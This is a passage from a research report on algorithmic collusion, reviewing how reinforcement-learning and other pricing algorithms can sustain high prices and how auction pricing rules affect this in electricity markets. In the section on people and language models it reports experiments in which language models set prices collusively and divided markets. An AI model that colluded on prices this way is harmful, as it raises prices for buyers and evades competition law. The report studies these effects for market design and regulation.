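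This damages the price-cut test more than the original finding, because Calvano and colleagues had a second test. For each settled session, they compared each program's strategy with the best possible reply to its rival's. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing best replies along the path that prices actually took. The average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2%, whereas Seller 2 in the counterexample could raise its profit by 9%. If a seller charges more than would be most profitable in a single round and still cannot improve on its strategy, then undercutting must be unprofitable because of how its rival would respond. So about half of the sessions meet the strict definition of tacit collusion, which is a substantial share but well short of what Calvano and colleagues imply by "systematically".

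### Too little exploration

A program can also keep its price up because it underestimates what undercutting would earn. In the earlier example, two 100 MW power stations with a cost of $20 per MWh face demand of 100 MW. Suppose each can offer at either $100 or $70 per MWh, with no memory and a discount factor of zero. If both offer $100, each earns $4,000 an hour. A station that offers $70 alone earns $5,000, but if both offer $70, each earns only $2,500.

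Suppose the stations happened to try 70 mostly at the same times, so that each estimates that it earns 2,500. Once both offer 100, neither has a reason to try 70 again, and the price stays at the cap because both underestimate what a station would earn by offering 70 alone. If they keep experimenting occasionally, one of them will eventually be alone at 70 and earn 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, nine such results lift its estimate above 4,000, and it switches. Its rival, which now sells nothing at 100, soon follows. The high price therefore lasts only if the programmer turns exploration off before the ninth result.

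Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argued that this happens in many Q-learning experiments. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, they found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough. Den Boer and colleagues cite a related result by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which prices fell to the competitive level when programs also calculated what they would have earned at other prices. Power bidders could often make that calculation, at least where the operator publishes all the offers afterwards.

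This finding is compatible with Calvano and colleagues' result that profit gains tended to be larger when exploration was extensive, because their result concerns how much programs explore in total, not whether they ever stop. In their design exploration always dies out, so more of it means more practice before a period without experiments. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, programs that kept choosing at random 10% of the time reached collusive strategies much less often. When the random share is above roughly one half, no strategy with a threat is an equilibrium in that market, presumably because such an erratic rival can't punish reliably. Exploration that never stops would thus make both mistaken estimates and learned threats less likely.

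Both causes can operate in the same market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that use reinforcement learning in a financial market. Where random trading added little noise and many investors paid no attention to information, the traders sustained high profits through price-trigger strategies, in which a suspicious price sets off a punishment. Under other conditions, profits were high because of a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, in which traders discard profitable options too early. If that carries over to electricity, high profits in a windy region with unpredictable prices would be more likely to come from learning mistakes than from learned threats.

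### Estimation errors that push prices up together

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, choose the price that would earn the most on that curve, add the new result to the data, and repeat. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, proved that this method can raise prices as far as the monopoly level. The programs have no memory of rivals' prices and give no weight to the future, so high prices can arise even when the discount factor is zero.

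The error comes from leaving rivals' prices out of the demand curve. Suppose two sellers with no costs each sell 100 − 2p + r units, where p is the seller's own price and r is its rival's. The one-shot Nash price is 33.3 and the monopoly price is 50. If r has moved independently of p in the past, the seller correctly estimates that raising its price by one loses it two sales. If the two prices have always moved together, the same increase appears to lose only one sale, because the rival's increase sent a customer back. In general the estimated slope is

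−b + c × Cov(p, r) / Var(p),

where b is the effect of the seller's own price on its sales (2 here) and c is the effect of its rival's (1 here). With perfectly correlated prices the fitted curve is 100 − p, and the best price on that curve is 50. Each seller charges the monopoly price in the belief that it is alone in the market.

Earlier work got this result by assuming that the sellers' price experiments were correlated from the start, or by linking their prices in some other way. Baek and colleagues let the sellers experiment independently and showed that the correlation arises afterwards. Suppose both sellers experiment with prices around 20. The best price against a rival at 20 is 30, and each seller estimates roughly that, so both move from 20 to 30 at about the same time. Because their histories now include a large joint increase, both sellers underestimate how sensitive demand is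 to price. They raise their prices again, and the correlation persists.

The theorem requires symmetric sellers, linear demand, and sales that depend more on a seller's own price than on its rivals' prices. It also requires a long experimental phase followed by a long phase without experiments. The sellers' average experimental prices must lie on the same side of the Nash price and be similar enough that best replies to those averages would move every seller in the same direction. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of averages meet this condition. If both sellers experiment around the same average and vary their prices very little, the final price can be calculated exactly. In the example, an average of 20 leads to a final price of 50, and an average of 45, which is already between the Nash and monopoly prices, leads to 45.

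Sellers in one market usually start from similar prices, so these conditions are less restrictive than they sound. Baek and colleagues also simulated the Boston rental market, using demand estimates from real data, different products and non-linear demand. Prices again rose quickly above the Nash level. But the researchers also cite two 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and colleagues, in which sellers never stop experimenting. In those papers, independent experiments lead to the Nash price unless something else links the sellers.

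Power companies probably know more about their rivals than landlords do, so they are less likely to make such a crude error. But a bidder has the same problem if it uses past data to estimate how many sales it would lose by raising its offers, and every seller in that data raised its offers on the same hot afternoons.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without either a threat or a mistake, so banning threats and leaving firms to correct their own mistakes may not be enough to prevent them. One seller in their model uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average profit ends up at least as high as the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The other seller looks for a pricing policy that does well against this algorithm.

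An example shows how prices can stay high. Two sellers, a learner A and a rival B, have no costs. The cheaper one makes the only sale in each round, and the highest allowed price is 100. B charges 100 in a random 55% of rounds and 50 in the rest. A can sell in every round at 49 and earn 49 a round. At 99 it sells only when B charges 100, but it earns about 54 a round on average, so it settles at 99. B earns an average of 22.50 a round from its sales at 50. If B had tried to win every sale by undercutting, A would have cut its price too, and both would have earned almost nothing. Instead, customers pay about 77 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero. A has made no mistake, and B can't punish A because its prices don't depend on anything A does.

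Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a similar result for any no-regret learner, provided the other seller's policy earns at least as much as pricing at random. Both sellers receive a fixed share of monopoly revenue. The shares in the proofs are small, but numerical work suggests that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly price. Some learners meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means they could not have earned more by replacing one price with another every time they used it. Against such a learner, the other seller has a fixed random policy that makes the pair an equilibrium, so neither firm would want to replace its software. An audit that checked only the learner for regret would not detect a problem.

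The result requires one seller that adapts and another that sticks to a well-chosen formula. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also proved that when both sellers use common kinds of no-regret learner in this simple market, prices converge to the competitive level. It is easy to imagine a power market with an adaptive seller and a fixed-formula seller, but the model has a single winner in each round, so it resembles the 50 MW case from the start of this report much more than an auction with pivotal sellers.

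### Slow learning and identical rivals

Den Boer and colleagues also questioned whether any firm would use the Q-learning programs in these experiments. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to its discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle, and in the first 165 they priced at random more than 99% of the time. Random pricing earned about a quarter more than the Nash profit, but only because most of the 15 available prices were above the Nash price. If the available prices had been centred on the Nash price and started just above cost, random pricing would have earned 22% less than the Nash profit.

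This objection needs some care when applied to electricity. By den Boer and colleagues' own formula, a firm that discounts at 10% a year and bids every five minutes would care about profits more than 80 years ahead. It could still give its program a discount factor of 0.95. If the program took eight years to learn, the profits that followed would be worth a little under half as much to the firm today. The plan is unrealistic because fuel costs, power lines and rivals would all have to stay the same for eight years while the firm's offers were largely random. Matching the program's discount factor to the firm's own does not help either, because in the two-price market the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached one.

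To test how much training in a simulator would help, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so the programs had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time, which would still mean months at the NEM's pace. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm cannot learn its customers' demand in a simulator. This objection is stronger for shops than for power auctions, where the clearing rules are public and demand hardly responds to price in the short run. A power company's simulator would be much less reliable in modeling rivals than in modeling the rules and demand.

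Den Boer and colleagues also criticize the assumption that both firms use the same program. In the experiments, the rivals start at the same moment, with the same price list, learning rate, exploration schedule and initial estimates. Calculating those initial estimates requires knowing the profits from every pair of prices, which the firms supposedly do not know. To test what happens when the firms use different programs, den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that gives each price a weight based on its past profits and picks higher-weighted prices more often. The table gives the row player's gain on the same scale as before, but counts discounted profit over the whole run, with a discount factor of 0.9999.

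| | Against Exp3 | Against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses. The choice of software is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because two firms would do better if both used Q-learning, but each can earn more by switching to Exp3. (As before, the numbers are positive because the price list is high. With a list centred on the Nash price they are all negative, but a firm still does better with Exp3.) Similarly, Wang, Huang and Singh (2023) found in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* that a seller facing a reinforcement learner often earns more from an even simpler method, a fixed rule such as undercutting the lowest price, than from a learner of its own.

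The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* goes further and argues that so much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. That seems too strong, because a common supplier, which many NEM batteries already have, could synchronise its customers without any agreement between them. Those customers would not be independent learners, though.

Den Boer and colleagues do not claim that algorithmic collusion is impossible, and they would accept a demonstration in which demand is random and unknown to the firms, the firms are not synchronized at the start, success is measured by the profit the firms care about, and the program also does well against competitive rivals. They expect that such a program would need one part that learns to collude, another that learns to compete, and a mechanism for detecting the type of opponent and switching between the two. Den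 Boer and various co-authors have already built such programs deliberately, but this does not show whether one would emerge from ordinary profit-seeking software.

### Changing the algorithm

Calvano and colleagues left faster learning methods to later work. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of separate estimates with a neural network, so one result can improve many estimates at once. If simple programs can learn to collude, better ones might learn to do it faster.

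Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. They compared ordinary Q-learning with two deep methods in three kinds of two-seller market. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates long-run profits with a neural network, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing policy directly in small steps. Q-learners colluded most. DQN and PPO generally ended closer to the Nash price, and high prices were even less likely when the two deep methods competed with each other. When deep learners competed against Q-learners that had already finished training, the deep learners soon earned more. One of the three markets has capacity limits, but the higher-priced seller there sells nothing, so the result doesn't cover pivotal sellers.

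Deep-learning agents can still collude, however. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found that learning agents adopted collusive strategies when each had a limited stock to sell in repeated selling seasons, as airlines do. A battery that charges before each evening peak is in a somewhat similar position. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, also studies deep-learning systems that sustain supracompetitive prices and tries to identify the strategy they have learned.

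Simpler learners mostly compete. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* covers bandit algorithms, whose only feedback is the profit from the price they chose and which keep no record of rivals' prices. It proves that one large class of them, including Exp3, converges to roughly the Nash price when sellers are symmetric and demand either is linear or goes entirely to the cheapest seller. Most other bandits did the same in simulations. The exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), which produced higher prices. UCB always picks the price with the most optimistic plausible profit estimate. It involves no randomness, so in a market with little noise two copies try the same prices in the same order and never generate data on what undercutting would earn. Prices fell quickly when one seller used a different algorithm, and the effect was much weaker with more than three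 sellers.

Learned punishment thus persists when sellers move alternately instead of simultaneously, and under moderate changes in costs and demand. It has not held up well when the algorithm changes, at least in standard markets. The high prices from identical UCB programs disappear when the programs differ. The estimation error that Baek and colleagues describe can raise prices without carefully tuned exploration, but only if sellers ignore each other's prices and stop experimenting. The result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues holds for the widest range of learners on one side of the market, but it fails if the other side uses a common learner of the same kind.

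No general theorem is likely to replace these varied results. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) derived a folk theorem for a wide range of learning methods, including Q-learning, in repeated games where players have limited memory. Folk theorems establish that a repeated game allows many outcomes, from competitive to fully collusive. Which outcome learners reach depends on details such as their starting points, and the experiments differ in these details.

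### People and language models

High prices between programs are a reason to worry about software only if human traders would have competed harder. Calvano and colleagues did not compare the two directly, but they cite a survey of laboratory experiments by Potters and Suetens, which found that tacit collusion was frequent among two human sellers, rare among three and almost absent among four or more. Four Q-learners still kept a profit gain of 0.56. In some later experiments, though, groups of three or four people coordinated about as well as the programs. The comparison is also rough because the laboratory subjects had far fewer rounds to learn than the programs. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people and reinforcement learners in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as den Boer and colleagues' two-price market.

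Large language models change the argument about time. A Q-learner starts with no useful knowledge and has to go through thousands of price wars to learn their effect, but a language model may not need to, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about competition and cartels. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024, when even the best models were far less capable than today's. In one, by Fish and colleagues, language models that set prices engaged in price fixing. In the other, by Lin and colleagues, models that chose quantities divided up the markets between them.

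If a model can keep prices high from its first weeks in a market, den Boer and colleagues' point about 400,000 rounds no longer applies to it, but their point about identical rivals still does, perhaps more strongly. Few companies can train a leading language model, so two competing generators could easily use the same one. The same training would then shape both generators' bids, even if they never communicated and each wrote its own instructions.

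## Auction experiments that compare pricing rules

Sellers in the shop experiments always received the price they posted, but an auctioneer can choose what the winner pays. If this pricing rule affects how learning programs bid, a power market could make collusion less likely by changing that rule alone. Economists have tested this mostly in single-item auctions, which differ from power auctions in important ways.

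The bidders in many of these experiments are buyers, so low bids rather than high offers hurt the auctioneer. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, as under pay-as-bid pricing. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects only whether it wins, so it can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it.

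### Why Q-learners bid low in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let two Q-learners bid against each other in a million auctions and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The item was worth 1 to both programs, which could bid any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. Each program kept one running estimate for each bid and no record of earlier auctions. Both bidding 0.95 is a one-shot Nash equilibrium in first-price and second-price auctions, and both bidding 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction. The programs learned to bid 0.95 in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction the seller's average revenue was only 0.24.

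The theory of repeated games doesn't predict this gap. With a fine price grid, bidders need a discount factor of about one half under both rules to keep bids low by threat of punishment, and schemes in which bidders take turns winning are easier to sustain in second-price auctions. Programs without memory can't carry out such schemes anyway.

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the incentive to outbid a rival by as little as possible. Suppose X and Y both bid 0.20. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.40 per auction on average. X tries 0.25, wins every time, earns 0.75 and stays there. Y now wins nothing, so its estimate of what 0.20 earns falls and it tries other bids. If it settles on 0.25, the two share the wins again, but each earns only 0.375. X's estimate for 0.25 falls towards that level, while its estimate for 0.20 still reflects the 0.40 it earned earlier, so X tries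 0.20 again. Y would then gain by staying at 0.25, but sharing the wins has lowered its estimate for 0.25 too, and both may happen to return to 0.20 at about the same time. Bids also fall from higher levels, because the best reply to a low bid is one step above it. If both bid 0.95 and X drops to 0.20 for a while, Y earns 0.05 by staying at 0.95 and 0.75 by dropping to 0.25.

A second-price auction lacks this downward pressure. A bidder facing a rival at 0.20 pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. The losing bidder's search then pushes both bids up until they reach the highest bid on the list.

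Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. One possibility was that second-price auctions are competitive simply because one bid is best whatever the rival does. Making the winner pay a mixture of the two bids removes that property, yet low bids became common only gradually as the weight on the winner's own bid grew. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids made little difference. Starting both programs at low bids also made little difference, provided they explored enough afterwards. An artificial push towards low bids during exploration produced low bids in second-price auctions as well, but this test is the least convincing because such a push would lower bids whatever the original cause.

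Bids also stayed low when the programs kept choosing bids at random in one auction out of a thousand for 100 million auctions. The two programs moved among several pairs of low bids without settling on any. So the result doesn't depend on exploration ending, though one in a thousand is very little exploration. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe the outcome as tacit collusion. It fails the stricter test of Calvano and colleagues because neither program punishes the other.

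A third bidder made low bids less common but did not eliminate them. A minimum price of 0.20 removed the bids below it but otherwise changed the pattern little. Adding bids below zero, which could never win, made the programs settle on the lowest winning bid more often. While both programs are still bidding at random, a bid of 0.05 normally loses almost every time, but it wins more often, and so looks better, if some of the rival's random bids are below zero.

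### Telling bidders what would have won

In the experiments above, each bidder learned only whether it had won. Banchio and Skrzypacz then told both bidders the lowest bid that would have won, and let them use it to update their estimates for every bid at once. Revenue in the first-price auction rose almost to the competitive level.

In the example, once X and Y both bid 0.25, X can work out that 0.20 would have earned nothing in the latest auction. X's outdated estimate for 0.20 then falls quickly, which weakens its reason to return to that bid. Google began giving bidders the information needed to work this out in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that remember past bids might instead use the same information to take turns winning.

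### Results with other bidding algorithms

Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, repeated the comparison with several kinds of bidder. Most of the experiments varied six to ten features of the market and the software at once. In the table, contextual bandits are programs that use current information about an item's value to learn which bid earns the most immediately. LinUCB picks the bid with the highest plausible estimate of earnings, while Thompson sampling picks based on a random draw from the plausible estimates. Budget-pacing programs scale their bids up or down to keep spending on track with a fixed budget, as many advertisers' programs do.

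| Bidding method | First-price revenue relative to second-price | Effect of four bidders instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | +0.8% | +21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% | +24% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% | +57% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | +21% |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative rule | +9.0% | +54% |
| Budget pacing, feedback controller | +28.7% | +37% |

The top row is closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, but it doesn't show the revenue gap they found. This is partly because Rawat averages over very different settings, including programs with a discount factor of zero and programs that update every estimate at once. First-price auctions did relatively worse when bidders valued the future and when they updated only the estimate for the bid they had made, as Banchio and Skrzypacz would expect. But Rawat estimates that these two settings together shift the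 revenue gap by only about 0.16, compared with a gap of 0.71 in the earlier experiment. The estimates also imply that first-price revenue itself was slightly higher when the programs did not use hindsight, which contradicts the claim that feedback raises revenue.

Differences in exploration probably explain much of the rest. Under Banchio and Skrzypacz's main settings, each program bids at random only about 125 times in a million auctions, though its optimistic starting estimates also lead it to try different bids. Some of Rawat's Q-learners also explore by bidding at random, and they do so tens of thousands of times in 100,000 auctions. The collapse of first-price revenue to 0.24 therefore seems specific to one way of setting up Q-learning, while a smaller disadvantage for first-price auctions appears under several learning methods.

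Budget pacing reverses the ranking of the pricing rules. A pacing program sets its bid from the item's value and a multiplier that depends on past spending. The formula doesn't adjust the bid to land just above a rival's, so the program pays more when the winner pays its own bid, at least until the budget limits spending under both rules. With the feedback controller, first-price auctions earned more mainly where budgets were loose.

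Power stations don't have a budget to spend on selling electricity, so this reversal doesn't carry over directly. But a battery that has to ration a limited charge across the day has a somewhat similar problem, and its bids may depend more on how much charge is left than on its rivals. Tight budgets also lower bids, and someone looking for collusion can't tell this apart from learned restraint using revenue figures alone. Rawat therefore avoids the word "collusion" and calls all such shortfalls bid suppression.

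The number of bidders had a larger effect than the payment rule under every method in the table. The effect of the payment rule depends on the method, however, and the 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing.

### Two procurement studies that disagree

In procurement the auctioneer buys and the bidders sell, as in a power auction. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026) simulated two Q-learners competing for government contracts. The seller with the lower offer won the contract at the price it had offered, and tied sellers split the contract. Neither seller had any costs, and each could offer any multiple of 1/6 from 0 to 1. After 100,000 auctions the average offer was about 0.6, and even the fifth percentile of a seller's offers across 100 runs was 0.5.

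Tai compares this with a competitive offer of 1/6. But the grid is so coarse that both sellers offering 1/3 is also a one-shot Nash equilibrium. Each earns 1/6 on average, the same as it would earn by undercutting to 1/6 and winning the whole contract. The offers were therefore 3.6 or 1.8 times the competitive level, depending on which equilibrium is the benchmark. With three sellers the average offer fell to 1/3, which is above the competitive level in that case because a seller would earn more by undercutting.

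Tai's programs could remember both offers from the previous auction. In one run, a program learned to offer 1/6 after its offer of 2/3 was undercut by an offer of 1/2. Tai says this suggests punishment. A stronger test would compare each program's strategy with the best possible reply, as Calvano and colleagues did.

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. In their model of procurement, sellers choose between two offers, a fair price and a higher collusive price. If anyone offers the fair price, sellers who offered the collusive price earn nothing. With equal sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the average share of auctions in which two equal sellers made each pair of offers.

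| Algorithm | Both fair | Both collusive | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Mostly best offer, sometimes random | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| D3QN, a form of deep Q-learning | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

Only the UCB programs often coordinated on the high price, because identical copies choose the same prices at the same time, as in the shop experiments. With five unequal sellers, the UCB programs offered the collusive price together in only 8% of auctions. The deep Q-learners' combined bids were almost exactly what two programs would produce if each independently bid the high price 40% of the time.

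In both studies, the winner receives the price it offered, so the payment rule can't explain why their results differ, but differences in memory probably can. The three simplest methods in Sadoune and colleagues' study have no memory, so they cannot punish undercutting. MAPPO and D3QN receive information about the past, but only as averages over all auctions so far. After 10,000 auctions, undercutting once changes such an average by one part in 10,000, which is hardly enough to prompt retaliation. In Tai's market, undercutting immediately changes the situation to which the rival's program responds.

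Colluding is also more profitable in Tai's market. When both sellers offer 2/3 instead of 1/6, each earns four times as much. Sadoune and colleagues assume that the collusive price is at most twice the fair one, so colluding can at most double a seller's earnings. Tai also reports offers at the end of training, whereas Sadoune and colleagues report shares as running averages that include the early experiments, which understate coordination that develops late.

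Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists tacit coordination. That conclusion seems too broad, because they did not test a program that could react to its rivals' latest offers. Tai's result is narrower but closer to conditions in power markets such as the NEM, where sellers can observe a lot about their rivals' recent behaviour.

### Simulated power auctions under both rules

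Researchers simulated learning sellers in power auctions long before the recent interest in algorithmic collusion. When regulators in England and Wales proposed replacing uniform pricing with pay-as-bid, they expected wholesale prices to fall by around 10%. Bower and Bunn (1999), in *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, tested the proposal before it took effect. They modeled the generating companies as programs that learned profitable bids, and compared four markets, with daily or hourly bidding under each pricing rule.

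Prices were lowest under the existing arrangement, daily bidding with uniform pricing, and highest under the proposed one, hourly bidding with pay-as-bid pricing. *Model-Based Comparisons of Pool and Bilateral Markets* (2000), a journal article by the same researchers, reports the same ranking. *Experimental analysis of the efficiency of uniform-price versus discriminatory auctions* (2001) also examines the choice of payment rule.

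Bower and Bunn argue that hourly bidding let sellers charge more at peak times without pricing themselves out of the rest of the day, and made tacit collusion easier. They argue that pay-as-bid changed how baseload plants, the cheap stations that run almost all the time, bid. Under uniform pricing, many of these plants offered their power at zero and let costlier plants set the price. Once they received only their own offers, they had to guess the clearing price and often asked too much, which reduced the competition facing costlier plants. Friedman's argument attributes this extra cost of ignorance to pay-as-bid. However, the agents learned by fairly simple rules, and the model left out the interaction between bilateral trading and the balancing market, where the grid operator corrects last-minute imbalances.

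*Learning agents in an artificial power exchange* (Guerci and Ivaldi, 2008) varied the level of demand and used two learning methods. One was based on work by Marimon and McGrattan and aimed at immediate profit, and the other was Q-learning, which took later profit into account. Pay-as-bid made collusive behaviour less rewarding when demand was low, but the difference between the pricing rules was negligible when demand was high.

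One-shot market power could produce the same pattern. The table shows the average price that buyers pay in a one-shot equilibrium between the two 60 MW stations from the theory above, when each has a cost of $20 per MWh and the price cap is $100.

| Demand | Uniform pricing, equilibrium at the cap | Pay-as-bid |
|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 100 | 43 |
| 100 MW | 100 | 84 |
| 115 MW | 100 | 97 |

Under pay-as-bid, both stations compete to avoid being left with the unsold capacity. Near full capacity there is hardly any left to avoid, so the two rules give almost the same price. (Below 60 MW, the price falls to cost under both rules.)

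Vanelli and colleagues recount that the debate reopened in 2021, when high electricity prices led the EU's agency for energy regulators to consider alternatives to uniform pricing. *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis, 2025) contributed theory and simulations. Its sellers use Hedge, a no-regret method related to Exp3 that also uses what every other offer would have earned. One of its markets, scaled to a demand of 100 MW, has four sellers with 30 MW each, no costs and a price cap of 800. Any three sellers can supply only 90 MW, so each is pivotal.

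Under uniform pricing, the price quickly rose to the cap of 800 and stayed there, while under pay-as-bid it moved in cycles. The sellers undercut one another until the price was about 267, where selling 30 MW earns no more than selling the leftover 10 MW at the cap. Then one seller jumped back to 800, the others raised their offers to just below it, and the undercutting started again. The average pay-as-bid price was well below 800, compared with about 320 in the symmetric one-shot equilibrium.

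The high uniform price in this market can be explained without collusion, because 800 is a one-shot Nash price. Hedge keeps no record of who undercut whom and does not threaten retaliation. The simulation shows that learners reach this equilibrium easily, but that the cheaper equilibria some markets have under uniform pricing are harder to reach. In a second market, with three unequal sellers, uniform pricing had an equilibrium cheaper than any under pay-as-bid, but the programs still ended up receiving higher payments under uniform pricing.

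Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that, with any number of sellers, the most expensive equilibrium under pay-as-bid never costs more than the most expensive one under uniform pricing, and costs strictly less in a large family of markets. Like Fabra's theorem, this result favours pay-as-bid, but it concerns a single auction, so punishment plays no part in it. Caragiannis and colleagues cite two simulations with Q-learners, one by Liu and colleagues (2012) and one of a balancing market by Viehmann and colleagues. Both found higher prices under uniform pricing.

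Most of the later comparisons therefore contradict Bower and Bunn, but the markets differ. In the four-seller market, all sellers have the same cost and can raise the price. Bower and Bunn's result depended on low-cost plants with little influence on the price, which made the market more competitive when they offered at zero than when they tried to guess the clearing price. A market with many such plants and few pivotal sellers might well have lower prices under uniform pricing.

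### From one item to many megawatts

A uniform-price power auction does not always work like a second-price auction, although in both the winner's price often differs from its own bid. If two 100 MW stations compete for 100 MW of demand, the last accepted offer is the winner's own, so uniform pricing and pay-as-bid are the same auction. The first-price experiments, not the second-price ones, therefore apply to both rules in that market, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's result is not a reason to prefer uniform pricing there.

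Setting the price at the first rejected offer would restore the second-price rule there, because the loser's offer would set the price. It would not do so with two 60 MW stations, because a large seller in a multi-unit auction can have part of its capacity accepted and the rest rejected. The higher bidder would sell 40 MW and its remaining 20 MW would be the first rejected offer, so its own bid would still set the price it receives.

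The second-price result is a better guide to sellers too small to affect the price, though a single-item auction doesn't fully capture even their situation. In the British market simulated in *PowerMarketJax* (2026), cheap nuclear units almost never set the uniform price, so they learn little from raising their own offers, but they are paid whatever price a costlier plant sets.

Part of the first-price mechanism should carry over to pay-as-bid, because a seller whose accepted offer is far below the clearing price can earn more by raising it to just under that price. A program can learn this without memory or threats. The reluctance to compete after both bidders have raised their prices may carry over too, but it depends on outdated estimates, and a power seller's estimates would also become outdated as demand and fuel costs change.

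The findings on feedback are harder to apply to power auctions. After a single-item auction, a bidder needs only one number to work out what every other bid would have earned. A small power seller can do nearly the same with the clearing price. A large seller changes the price by changing its own offer, so it needs its rivals' entire bid stacks, which would also let a program with memory detect undercutting. Rothkopf (1997), whom Bower and Bunn cite, suggested delaying the release of bids in power auctions to hinder collusion, roughly the opposite of what Google did. The better policy depends on whether the bidders are programs with no memory and poor estimates or programs that can recognise and punish a rival. The single-item experiments tested the benefit of disclosure only on programs without memory.

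Sellers in the NEM also have far more choices than Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs, which had 19 possible bids. A seller that divided its capacity into ten equal blocks could distribute them among its ten price bands in 92,378 ways, not counting the choice of prices. A Q-learner with a separate estimate for each arrangement would need far longer to try them all, so a practical program has to simplify the choice or generalise from one arrangement to another. Either could change which prices it learns to charge.

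## Simulated power markets with learning generators and batteries

Simulations of whole power markets usually reduce the number of choices in a bid stack and let the program generalise from one offer to another. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's experiments, each generator chooses a single number, which a formula turns into a full bid stack. A neural network then applies what the program learns about one offer to similar offers. These simplifications let the simulations include physical details that single-item auctions lack, such as transmission lines that fill up, plants with unequal costs, and batteries that have to buy power before they can sell it.

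### Four generators on a seven-bus network

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market has four generators and seven buses, the points where power enters or leaves the network. They adapted it from a test system in Esmaeili Aliabadi and Chan's *The emerging threat of artificial intelligence on competition in liberalized electricity markets* (2022). Strongly collusive equilibria can arise in the original system by design. The experiment can therefore show whether learners find a collusive outcome where one is available, but not how common such markets are.

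| Generator | Capacity (MW) | Cost, no differences (€/MWh) | Cost, medium differences | Cost, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 42 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| G2 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| G5 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| G6 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW and does not respond to price. The 18 markets combine three levels of demand, three sets of costs, and a network with or without line limits. Within each market, only the bids change from one auction to the next. Without line limits, no generator is pivotal, because any three of them can supply at least 115 MW.

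Each generator divides its capacity into 12 equal blocks and chooses a slope between 0 and 4,000. Its offers start just above its true cost and rise from block to block, more steeply when the slope is higher. A generator with a cost of 20 and a slope of 240, for example, offers its first block at 30 euros per MWh, its second at 50, and its last at 250.

The programs learn with TD3, a deep-learning method in which one neural network, the actor, chooses the bid, and others, the critics, estimate the long-run profit from that choice. The actor's inputs are its own past bids, sales and profits, and the past price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs for 100,000 auctions in each market, which would take just under a year at the NEM's pace. Bids were random in the first 4,000 auctions, and exploration then gradually stopped. The discount factor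 was 0.99.

Over the last 10,000 auctions, prices were modestly above the marginal-cost level in the markets without line limits and much further above it in the markets with them. In the markets with line limits, the markup rose with demand and fell as the cost differences grew.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose the most suspicious markets for closer testing. They required fairly stable bids and at least one generator that could gain in the short run by changing its offer, and they excluded markets in which every generator bid at its upper limit. Three markets qualified, and all had line limits.

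### Three tests for collusion

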